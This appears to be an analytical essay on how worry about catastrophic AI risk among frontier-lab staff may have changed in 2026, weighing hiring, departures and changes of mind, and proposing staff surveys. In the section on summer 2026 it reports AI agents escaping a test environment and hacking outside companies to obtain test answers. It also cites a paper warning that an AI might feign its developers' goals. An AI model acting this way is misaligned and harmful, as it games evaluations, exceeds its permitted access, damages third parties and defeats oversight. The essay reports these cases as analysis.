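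The statement does not mention extinction, give a probability or call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now.

A signature shows support for a request, and people with very different estimates of catastrophic risk could support the same one. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might sign because preparing takes little effort, while someone who puts it at 40% might refuse because she distrusts the US government more than she distrusts her employer.

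The signatories' comments show that their views differ widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace of development is dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are most likely, but that the chance of a catastrophe is high enough to take seriously. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, calls building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that some signatories have doubts about pacing itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good if governments handle it badly, but signed because he would prefer a planned attempt to a panicked one.

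Mowshowitz thought the statement was deliberately vague. Nate Soares complained that "emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of their test environments today or to future machines that wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought a blunter statement would have attracted far fewer signatures. He also took the statement as proof that many lab employees are "terrified" of what may come next. Some clearly are, but Hadfield and Kratzer also signed it, so we can't tell how many from the number of signatures.

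### Who signed, and how many did not

On the first day, 1,134 people signed, and by 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The table shows the main employers on that list and the signing rates Trask calculated the same evening from slightly later counts.

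| Employer | Signatories in the saved list | Trask's count | People on LinkedIn | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

These rates are rough. Anthropic's would be 10.3% with the 5,300 employees in its filing, and OpenAI's would be 4.4% with the 8,000 it was planning for. Google's signatories include people outside Google DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, but the headcount of 10,219 is far too small for all of Google and must be mostly Google DeepMind. The true rate for DeepMind is therefore probably below 1.9%. A rate for all of Meta would mean little because so many of its employees have nothing to do with frontier AI.

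Anthropic's rate is still two to three times OpenAI's on any of these figures. Its staff may be more worried, as we would expect if it hires for its mission, but they may also have felt freer to sign. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement and that both companies officially endorsed it. Anthropic had called for a similar mechanism in June, so employees who signed were agreeing with a position it already held. The result would look the same if staff at the two labs were equally worried but those at Anthropic were three times as willing to sign.

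Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had also helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The Decoder reports that two non-profit organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. It was therefore not a staff protest against employers, and signing it was probably less risky than signing a protest would have been. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may dislike publicity, but others may have thought that company endorsement would not protect them.

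Nine out of ten Anthropic employees did not sign the statement on the first day. Some must have been on holiday, busy, or unaware of it, and others may have thought it went too far or not far enough. Nobody asked them, so we can't count them as unworried.

Several signatories also had reasons to sign besides their own level of worry. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expected coordination to become possible once people at different labs could see that others also wanted to slow down. A person with this motive has more reason to sign when many colleagues already have, so the signatures are not the independent judgements that Condorcet's jury theorem assumes.

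Senior people signed more often than their colleagues. Anthropic has seven co-founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and at least five of them signed. If the co-founders held half of the influence over Anthropic's stance and everyone else shared the other half equally, the signing rate weighted by influence would be about 41%, four times the rate by headcount. The one-half figure is arbitrary, but the co-founders do have a lot of formal power. Under the terms in the filing, a company they own holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the special shares for employees carry votes only on limited matters. But a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the board.

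An official endorsement is an even weaker measure of worry than a signature. In the same weeks, OpenAI also signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft organised the letter, and Anthropic did not sign it. Willison reads it as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting such models on safety grounds. A company can consistently support both letters, but the pace of AI is harder to control once powerful models are freely available.

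### People who had signed before

Some of the most prominent signatories had made stronger public statements about AI years earlier, so the statement is weaker evidence that they had changed their minds than it would be if they had never warned about AI before. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it.

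Of those three, only Amodei is among the executives at the top of the 2026 list. In 2023 he agreed that extinction was a serious risk, and in 2026 he asked the government to help build tools for slowing AI down. The later request is more specific, but it describes the danger in milder terms. Neither this change nor his published figures, 25% in 2025 and the range of 10% to 25% that Nolan cites, show that his estimate of the risk went up.

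Anca Dragan and Dawn Song also signed both statements, in 2023 as professors at the University of California, Berkeley. By 2026 Dragan was in charge of AI safety and alignment at Google, and Song was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, which makes both of them joiners in the formula. Their moves added two people who had publicly worried about extinction to the companies' senior staff, and neither had to change her mind for that to happen.

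*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a June letter from current and former employees of frontier labs, lists dangers that include losing control of AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". The signatories asked the companies to let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Seven people signed by name, and at least three of those names are also on the 2026 list. Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind both times. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed in 2024 as former OpenAI employees, and their names are listed under Anthropic in 2026.

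Nanda stayed at the same lab, but his public request changed. Saunders and Ziegler were already concerned when they moved between groups connected to different labs. Jan Leike made a similar move in May 2024, when he resigned from OpenAI, complained publicly that safety had become less important there than new products, and joined Anthropic. If he was more worried than the average employee at both companies, his move lowered the average level of concern at OpenAI and raised it at Anthropic in the same month.

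These people are not typical. People who sign open letters about AI tend to have signed one before, and only a few hundred people, many of them academics, signed the 2023 statement. Most of the 1,324 signatories in 2026 are much less well known, and many were probably not working in the field three years earlier. The list alone does not show whether they were worried before they joined, though their careers may.

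### What the signatories say changed

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories added a comment, and a few described a change in their thinking. Matthew Rahtz had spent three years testing AI capabilities at Google and wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan had worked in AI for ten years and kept being surprised no matter how often she revised her predictions. Alex Cloud, at Anthropic, wrote his own code a year ago and now gives instructions to Claude, the company's AI model, which runs the experiments for him. Mowshowitz quotes Geoff Penington of OpenAI as saying he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now partly wishes they were harder.

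This is the most direct evidence in the public record that people who stayed at labs changed their minds, but it is mostly about how fast AI is improving. Someone can conclude that AI is improving faster than she expected without becoming more worried about extinction, as the superforecasters in LEAP may have done. The comments also describe past views from memory. Only 6% of signatories commented, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so.

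Other comments point to selection instead. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he believed highly capable AI could go very well or very badly. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic linked to an essay about restraining AI development that he had published in March, four months before the statement. A signature from someone already concerned about AI risk is weak evidence about what happened in July.

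### Researchers at labs and at universities

Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth.

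Selection could explain the gap between the two groups. A young researcher who expects machines to take over AI research within five years has a strong reason to join a lab where that might happen, while one who finds the idea far-fetched may prefer a professorship. Labs may also prefer to hire people who share their expectations.

The gap between lab researchers and academics could also come from exposure. Lab researchers use models that the public has not seen, and they watch those models take over parts of their work. Seventeen of Field's interviewees expected labs or governments to increasingly keep their most capable systems for internal use. If they are right, academics will have less and less of the evidence lab researchers have, and the gap could grow even if nobody changes jobs.

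Socialisation is a third possibility, because someone surrounded by people who expect explosive growth may come to expect it too. Field and colleagues interviewed each person once, so they could not tell these explanations apart. Their sample of 25 people is also too small to estimate the gap precisely. The line between the two groups is also unclear, since The Decoder describes Song as both a Berkeley professor and a Meta vice-president.

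### The summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026, a week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Axios, Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

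The breach may have frightened people at the labs into writing the statement. Turnover during that week can't explain it, because only about 2% of even Anthropic's fast-growing staff would have joined in seven days. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the breach a "clear and undeniable warning sign" in his comment, so it influenced at least one signatory. In Mowshowitz's post, an OpenAI employee known as viemccoy similarly says that recent events had shown a need to spend more on alignment than people had thought.

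But the statement concerns the automation of AI research, not escapes from test environments, and Anthropic had been warning about automated research since early June, when it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. Several companies and two non-profits probably needed more than a week to agree on the text. The breach may have persuaded more people to sign a statement that was already being drafted. David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Nolan interviewed, guessed that many signatories felt a general unease with many causes.

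The pause is stronger evidence of a change in OpenAI's risk stance than the statement is, because stopping work costs money and signing a letter costs almost nothing. The same chief executive was in charge before and after the breach, so a new leader can't explain the pause. But a company whose models have just broken into another company's systems has good reasons to stop and repair its defences, even if nobody there has changed their estimate of extinction risk. The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders took the failure seriously, but not how far their worry extends beyond failures of that kind.

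Jacob Coxon signed the statement in July and resigned from Anthropic in September, so he was willing to express some concern in public before he left. Even if his estimate was 80 points higher than his colleagues' average, his leaving would have lowered the average of 5,300 people by only 0.015 points.

His resignation mattered more for what it led others to say. Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him, has stayed at the lab and had also signed in July. Hubinger's concern dates back to at least 2019, when he was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, several years before he joined Anthropic. *Risks from Learned Optimization* warned that an AI system might pretend to share its developers' goals until it could safely pursue its own. His public remarks in September therefore seem to reflect greater candour more than a new belief, though his estimate of the risk may also have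 risen since 2019.

Hubinger's candour may in turn have affected what the company said. The State of AI argued that if Anthropic played down the danger to investors, a senior employee's public statements would contradict its filing. A company in that position has a legal reason to mention extinction whatever its leaders believe. Anthropic's October filing did mention it, but Mowshowitz read the filing as committing the company to slow down only if the whole industry did. The warning to investors and the request to Washington could therefore both have come from people whose views had not changed.

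Paul Christiano also joined OpenAI's board in 2026. He had led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021, and in a 2023 post, *My views on “doom”*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. His appointment changed the makeup of the group with the most influence, and his view was public long before it. But OpenAI may have become more concerned first and chosen him as a result. Whether he counts as a joiner also depends on the dates compared, since he was at OpenAI in both 2020 and 2026.

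### How far each route explains the change

The best-documented change is in what people at the labs publicly say and ask for. Amodei, Nanda and Hubinger had all expressed concern years before 2026, and each has since made a new request or spoken more openly. Two large labs now officially support building the means to slow AI down. All of this could have happened without anyone raising their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

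There is also reasonable evidence that some staff who stayed changed their minds about how fast AI is improving, since several said so and described what had surprised them. The evidence that they became more worried about catastrophe is weaker, consisting mainly of OpenAI's decision to pause and a few comments about the Hugging Face breach.

New hires have changed the labs more than any event of the summer could have, because there are so many of them. Dragan, Song, Saunders and Ziegler were already concerned about catastrophic risk when they joined, but they are four people among many thousands, and nobody has published what the other new hires think. Departures are just as hard to assess. The best-known people who left were worried about risk, but those who leave because the subject bores them seldom say so publicly.

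Public records contain the least information about how influence shifts among people who stay. Anthropic's new shares give its co-founders more formal power, and the increase is legally binding and has a known date. But the company issued the shares for its flotation in November, too late to explain anything that happened in the summer. Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board changed its membership, but it doesn't show whether the board now has more say over releases.

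Public records don't even show whether average worry has risen or fallen. Suppose Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 put the risk of catastrophe at 20% on average, and all of them stayed and now say 30%. If the 4,360 people who have joined since say 12%, the company's average has fallen to about 15%. More than 500 employees could still have signed the statement in July despite that fall.

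## What data would settle the question for a frontier lab

Today's public records don't show whether average worry at a frontier lab has risen or fallen. If a lab published its staff's average estimate of catastrophic risk every two years, outsiders could tell, but they still wouldn't know whether anyone had changed their mind.

### What two averages allow

We know that 150 people stayed, 50 left and 350 joined at the lab that grew from 200 to 500 people while its average risk estimate fell from 15% to 8.4%. We don't know what any of these three groups thinks about the risk.

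On the first date, the 200 answers add up to 200 × 15 = 3,000 points. If the leavers all said 0%, the stayers account for all 3,000 points and average 3,000 ÷ 150 = 20%. If the leavers averaged 60%, they account for all 3,000 and the stayers average 0%. On the second date, the 500 answers add up to 4,200 points, so the stayers average between 0% and 4,200 ÷ 150 = 28%. The stayers' average could therefore have fallen by as much as 20 percentage points or risen by as much as 28.

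Neither extreme is believable, but the direction is still uncertain under much milder assumptions. One more figure from the lab would narrow the range considerably.

| What the lab also publishes | Possible change among stayers (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 to +28 |
| Leavers averaged 24% on the first date | −12 to +16 |
| Joiners average 6% on the second date | −6 to +14 |
| Both | +2 |

The joiners' average is more useful to know than the leavers' because there are so many more joiners. If the guess for joiners is 1 point too high, the estimate of the stayers' later average will be 350 ÷ 150 = 2.3 points too low. The same error for leavers shifts the estimate of the stayers' earlier average by only a third of a point. A lab that already runs anonymous staff surveys could get the joiners' average by also asking respondents when they started.

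The range is wider at a lab that has grown faster. Suppose all 940 people who worked at Anthropic at the end of 2024 are still among its 5,300 staff, and that the company's average has fallen from 20% to 15%. The 940 could now average anything from 0% to 85%, a change of between −20 and +65 points.

Surveying more often helps because fewer people join or leave between surveys. At the lab that doubles in size and loses a fifth of its staff every year, suppose the average risk estimate rises from 10% to 12% in a month. The change in the stayers' average must lie between −5.2 and +4.6 points. If we assume that neither the joiners nor the leavers averaged more than 30%, it must lie between +0.4 and +3.3 points, so the stayers became more worried on average. These ranges assume that everyone answered both surveys.

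### A panel of all staff

The best study would be a confidential panel survey run by an outside organisation. It would ask every employee the same question on their first day, every quarter after that, and on their last day. The question might be "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100?", and its wording should never change. The organisers can add better questions later, as long as they keep the old one.

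A few other questions would help explain a change in the main answer. Staff could estimate how likely rapid AI progress is and how dangerous AI would be with and without it, much as in LEAP. They could also say whether the lab should delay its next model, since an employee can become more worried and still want to carry on. Finally, they could guess their colleagues' average answer. If staff average 20% but think their colleagues average 5%, many are probably keeping their views to themselves.

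The organisers would link each person's answers to their start date, team, seniority and decision rights, which are the formal powers to approve, delay or veto a release. The lab should record the date whenever one of these powers passes to someone else. Without that record, the panel could measure what staff think but not how far influence had moved between them.

Surveying each employee in a randomly assigned week of the quarter would make it easier to tell which event caused a change than surveying everyone on the same day each quarter. At a lab of 5,300 people with 80% responding, about 326 would answer in each of the 13 weeks. The organisers could calculate how much each person's answer had changed since the previous quarter, then compare the changes among people surveyed just before an event with those among people surveyed just after it. If individual changes have a standard deviation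 of 10 points, this comparison would probably detect a jump of about 2.2 points from one week to the next.

The organisers should also survey a random tenth of staff only once a year. If the answers of people surveyed every quarter drift away from this group's, the repeated questions are probably changing their views. People who turned down job offers would give a comparison from outside the lab. The organisers should survey leavers once more six months after they go, when they have less reason to justify their resignation.

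The first survey round should take place before large numbers of staff leave. If many of Anthropic's newly rich staff leave in 2027, a panel that starts in 2028 will have no record of what they thought while they worked there.

### How many people it takes

For people surveyed twice, the number needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

where s is the standard deviation of individual changes and d is the shift to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. If s is 10 points and d is 2 points, n is 7.84 × 100 ÷ 4 = 196.

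If each survey draws a fresh sample, the required sample size depends on how much people's estimates differ from one another. It also doubles, because both averages contain sampling error. If estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, each survey needs 2 × 7.84 × 400 ÷ 4 = 1,568 people, eight times as many as when the same people are surveyed twice. Even then, the surveys would detect a change only in the average of everyone at the lab, not in the stayers' average.

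| Aim, with an 80% chance of success | Assumed standard deviation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-point shift among stayers | 10 (individual changes) | 196 |
| 1-point shift among stayers | 10 (individual changes) | 784 |
| 2-point shift among stayers who answer less consistently | 20 (individual changes) | 784 |
| 2-point difference between two groups' shifts | 10 (individual changes) | 392 in each group |
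| 2-point shift in the lab's average, fresh samples | 20 (estimates) | 1,568 in each survey |

The panel's advantage depends on people answering consistently. If their estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points and their changes have a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.875. That correlation may be too high to expect for a question about extinction. With a correlation of 0.5, the panel needs 784 people, half as many as each fresh sample would need.

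A lab with thousands of employees can easily meet these numbers, but its most influential groups are too small. With ten executives, the panel could reliably detect only shifts of about 9 points or more. It would make more sense to ask each executive several times a quarter and study each person's answers separately.

Low response is a bigger problem than small samples, because inviting more people doesn't fix it. Suppose the stayers who answer both surveys have gone up by 2 points on average, and the average change among the rest is between −5 and +5 points.

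| Stayers who answer both surveys | Invitations needed to get 196 pairs | Possible change among all stayers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 218 | +1.3 to +2.3 |
| 70% | 280 | −0.1 to +2.9 |
| 50% | 392 | −1.5 to +3.5 |
| 24% | 817 | −3.3 to +4.3 |

Under these assumptions, more than about 71% of stayers must answer both surveys for us to be sure that worry rose. Zhang and colleagues got replies from 24% of the researchers they recontacted, and got matched forecasts from only 14%. A lab should do better, since it can give people time to answer at work. But if 80% answer each survey, and skipping one is independent of skipping the other, only 64% will answer both.

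The organisers could reduce the problem by choosing some non-respondents at random and trying much harder to reach them, for example by phone. If 70% of stayers answer at first and 80% of the chosen non-respondents eventually answer, the share of stayers whose views remain unknown falls from 30% to the equivalent of 6%. This reduces the uncertainty from non-response from 1.5 points either way to 0.3, although the smaller follow-up sample adds some sampling error.

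### What outsiders could link together

No lab has published a panel like this, so outsiders have to use other records. The July 2026 list of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* is an obvious place to start. The copy akrolsmir saved gives employers and some job titles but no start dates, so an analyst would have to find each person's career history and then compare signing rates between long-serving and newer staff.

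The matching would be error-prone. Some people signed with a single name, such as "Shu" or "Jun", and others have names as common as John Lee. "Member of Technical Staff", the title many signatories give, indicates little about seniority. Almost a quarter of the signatories are anonymous, which could be enough to create a false difference. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 long-serving employees and 280 of its 4,000 newer ones sign by name. The signing rates are 10% and 7%, so the long-serving employees look more worried. But if another 120 newer employees signed anonymously, both rates are 10%.

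Differences between lists of signatories from different years may not reflect changes of mind, because the requests and the rules for inclusion also differed. The organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction published only the names of people who met a standard they had set. A junior engineer who appears only on the 2026 list may also have wanted to sign in 2023.

Researchers' publications go back further. An analyst could sort each author's papers by topic and see whose work shifted towards catastrophic risk, and when. Papers from before someone joined a lab are especially useful as evidence of selection, because the lab couldn't have influenced them. Papers written afterwards are harder to interpret, since employers assign projects and decide what to release. Suppose a team writes 30 papers on making models more capable and 10 on safety, and management blocks 20 of the capability papers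 for commercial reasons. The safety share of its published work doubles from 25% to 50%, although nobody has changed topic. A paper's topic is also an imperfect guide to its author's beliefs, since someone who works on safety may think extinction very unlikely.

Public statements at least have dates and are often about risk itself. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Jacob Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning. Axios noted that the Anthropic warnings came only days after OpenAI leaders, including Sam Altman, had said that AI was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase. When statements come this close together, each one may make the next easier to say, so the timing fits greater candour as well as it fits new beliefs. The best comparisons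 would use people who have answered the same interview question in several different years, but there are few of them.

Accounts from former staff can suggest which explanation to test. Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. They said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Nolan also reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. This is what we would expect if hiring had diluted the original staff's views. But five people's impressions of the culture can't show how views changed across a staff of 5,000, and a company can put more emphasis on sales without its staff becoming less afraid of AI.

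Internal messages would avoid relying on memory, because they record what people wrote at the time. Someone inside the lab could search them for explicit estimates and see whether the same person's figure changed. Counting mentions of extinction would be much less reliable. The count would rise after any widely read article, and Srivastava and colleagues' email study suggests that newcomers quickly pick up their colleagues' language, whatever they believe. Staff who learned of the search might also move their franker conversations elsewhere.

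### Prediction markets inside firms

In an internal prediction market, employees bet on questions such as whether a product will launch on time. Google started one in April 2005 and opened it to all staff. Each quarter, traders received artificial money to trade securities that paid out if a particular answer proved right. At the end of the quarter, Google exchanged their holdings for tickets in a raffle with $10,000 in prizes. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) linked the trades to each person's hiring date, desk, projects and managers, which makes its data unusually similar to what a lab would need.

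The traders were too optimistic about their employer. In markets with two possible outcomes, the outcome better for Google traded at an average price of 46% but paid out only about 20% of the time. New hires were more likely than other staff to bet on good outcomes, while longer-serving employees were better calibrated.

The optimism faded over the two and a half years of data. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a later study that added Ford and Koch Industries, found two reasons for such improvements. Traders did better as they gained experience, and people who had traded badly were more likely to stop. Prices alone would have shown that the market had become less optimistic, but not how much of the change came from learning and how much from unskilled traders dropping out. The researchers could see both effects because they could follow individual traders.

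A lab could also test whether colleagues influenced each other. In Google's prediction markets, a trader was 12% to 20% more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague sitting ten feet away had already done so. Google's US employees changed desks about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues checked whether people's bets also resembled those of their future neighbours. The resemblance was very weak, which suggests that sitting together made people's bets more alike, not that Google had seated like-minded people together. A lab that kept its seating plans could run the same test on its panel. However, the Google markets mostly concerned matters outside people's main jobs, and people may be harder to sway on a subject they have thought about for years.

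A lab could probably start such a market quickly. Google and Anthropic already have internal play-money markets, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a later Google market with more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees, though most of its contents are confidential.

A prediction market can't measure belief in extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Traders would sell a security that pays out on extinction at almost any price, however worried they were. The lab would have to ask about nearer events, such as whether a model will fail a particular safety test by June, but an employee might expect the model to pass and still fear later models.

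Markets also attract an unrepresentative group. Only 1,463 of the 6,425 Google employees with accounts ever placed a trade. Traders had worked there longer than other staff and were less likely to leave afterwards, so a market would tend to miss new hires and people about to leave, whose views are hardest to find out in other ways. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet that it would succeed, perhaps to impress management. Optimism also rose by 3 to 4 percentage points on a day when Google's shares gained 2%. If worry about AI also shifts with the day's news, that is another reason to spread the panel's surveys over the quarter.

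Secrecy would limit which questions a lab's market could cover. Google kept some projects out of its markets because too few employees were allowed to know about them. Seeing the prices could also tempt staff to bet elsewhere. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, US authorities charged a Google engineer in May 2026 over bets on outside markets, allegedly based on confidential company data. A lab's lawyers may not want thousands of employees to see a price for the failure of its next model.

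### Deciding in advance what each result would mean

People could make almost any result fit the explanation they favour if they interpret it only after seeing it. The organisers should therefore publish how they would interpret each possible result before they collect any data. The table gives one possible set of interpretations for a lab that has become more worried. For a lab that has become less worried, the patterns would be reversed.

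| Pattern | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Staff hired in every year become more worried within the same few weeks, but people who declined job offers do not | Stayers updated because of something at the lab |
| Stayers' answers stay level, and recruits are more worried than existing staff on their first day | Hiring |
| Stayers' answers stay level, and leavers had been calmer than they were since joining | Departures |
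| Leavers become more worried in the months before they resign | Changes of mind that led to resignations |
| Recruits arrive calmer than their teams and catch up within a year, while veterans' answers stay level | Socialisation |
| Nobody's answers change, but the influence-weighted average rises when a decision right passes between two stayers | Reweighting |
| Confidential answers stay level while the same people's public statements become more alarmed | Greater candour |
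| Staff and people who declined job offers become more worried together | Ambiguous: public evidence, or a fashion in the field |
| Every hiring year becomes steadily more worried, and each year's recruits start higher than the last | Ambiguous: events alone, or time at the lab combined with a change in recruitment |
| Stayers become more worried after worried recruits join their teams | Ambiguous: persuasion, or news that reached both groups |
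| Answers jump in the week that the chief executive announces her own estimate | Ambiguous: deference, candour, or evidence that she and the staff had both seen |

Better data could resolve some of the ambiguous cases. If the lab had assigned recruits to teams by lottery, it could separate the effect of persuasion from that of shared news. If the coin-toss survey described earlier had shown the same level of worry before and after the chief executive spoke, the jump in openly stated worry would most likely reflect greater candour. Comparing staff with people who declined job offers would help separate the effect of events from that of time at the lab.

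Several patterns can occur at once, so the organisers should report the size of each contribution as well as whether it appeared. They also need to define "level", because a change that is not statistically significant may still be large. With 196 matched people and changes that have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error is 1.4 points either way. Showing that the stayers moved by less than 1 point would require at least 384 people, even if their measured change were exactly zero. If the organisers test 20 teams separately, they should expect about one false alarm each quarter.

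Zhang and colleagues registered an analysis plan for their 2019 survey of AI researchers, later decided that another way of combining forecasts was better, and reported the change along with results from the original method. That seems a reasonable standard for a lab, because a rule against corrections would lock in any early mistake.

### Privacy, fear and who holds the data

Removing names would not make the panel anonymous, because a start date, a team and a job grade are often enough to identify someone. The outside researchers in the Google study saw ID numbers instead of names, but their data included the exact position of each person's desk, so anyone with a seating plan could probably have identified many of the traders.

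Averages can also reveal individual answers. Suppose a team of ten averages 12%, then one person resigns and the remaining nine average 8%. If none of the nine has changed their answer, the person who left must have said 10 × 12 − 9 × 8 = 48%. The organisers should therefore publish results only for large groups and add a little random noise to each average. Under one common standard (differential privacy with its main parameter set to 1), the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for a group of 500. For a team of ten it would be 14 points, which would make the average useless.

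Anonymity is also hard to protect for executives, whose views matter most for the lab's stance. An average of ten people's estimates can reveal individual answers, especially when everyone knows who has just gained or lost a veto. Some executives might agree to give their estimates on the record. For the others, the organisers could publish only whether the weighted average moved in the same direction as the staff's.

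Applicants can be afraid to speak openly about a lab even before it hires them. One would describe Anthropic's culture interview only anonymously, to avoid hurting future job prospects, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The first survey should come after a recruit signs her contract, when she has less reason to say what an interviewer wants to hear. People who have no contact with recruiters should run it, and she should know that the lab will never see her answer.

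Employees also have to trust that their answers will stay confidential if there is a lawsuit, since a court may be able to order whoever holds the answers to hand them over. Splitting the records would give partial protection. The lab would hold the list matching people to codes, and the outside organisation would hold the answers, labelled only by code. Neither could identify a person's answers alone, although a court could still demand both sets of records. Destroying the codes after a fixed period would be safer, but would prevent researchers from following people beyond that period.

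The lab itself may have more to fear. If a survey found that half its engineers put the chance of extinction above 20%, shareholders or regulators could ask why the company's public statements sounded calmer. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the results might even become evidence. Some lawyers would surely advise a lab not to run the survey. Agreeing to publish only group results, after a delay of perhaps six months, would make embarrassing headlines less likely. But the lab should fix the date and contents of each release in advance, because if it could cancel one, it would be tempted to publish only reassuring results.

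The lab's personnel department is a poor choice to hold the data, since employees would worry about their careers. A government agency would be more independent, but staff might fear leaks or political use of their answers. A university survey centre or an institute that already runs expert panels seems best, provided it does not depend on the lab for money. The Google research would not fully meet that condition, because Cowgill worked at Google and had helped to start the markets.

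Ideally, one organisation would hold the data for several labs. In separate panels, Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, would have appeared as two unrelated people. With a shared panel, researchers could see whether the views of people like him changed before the move, after it, or not at all. They could also compare a lab's staff with people doing similar work at its rivals, which would help separate the effect of the employer from the effect of news that reached the whole industry.
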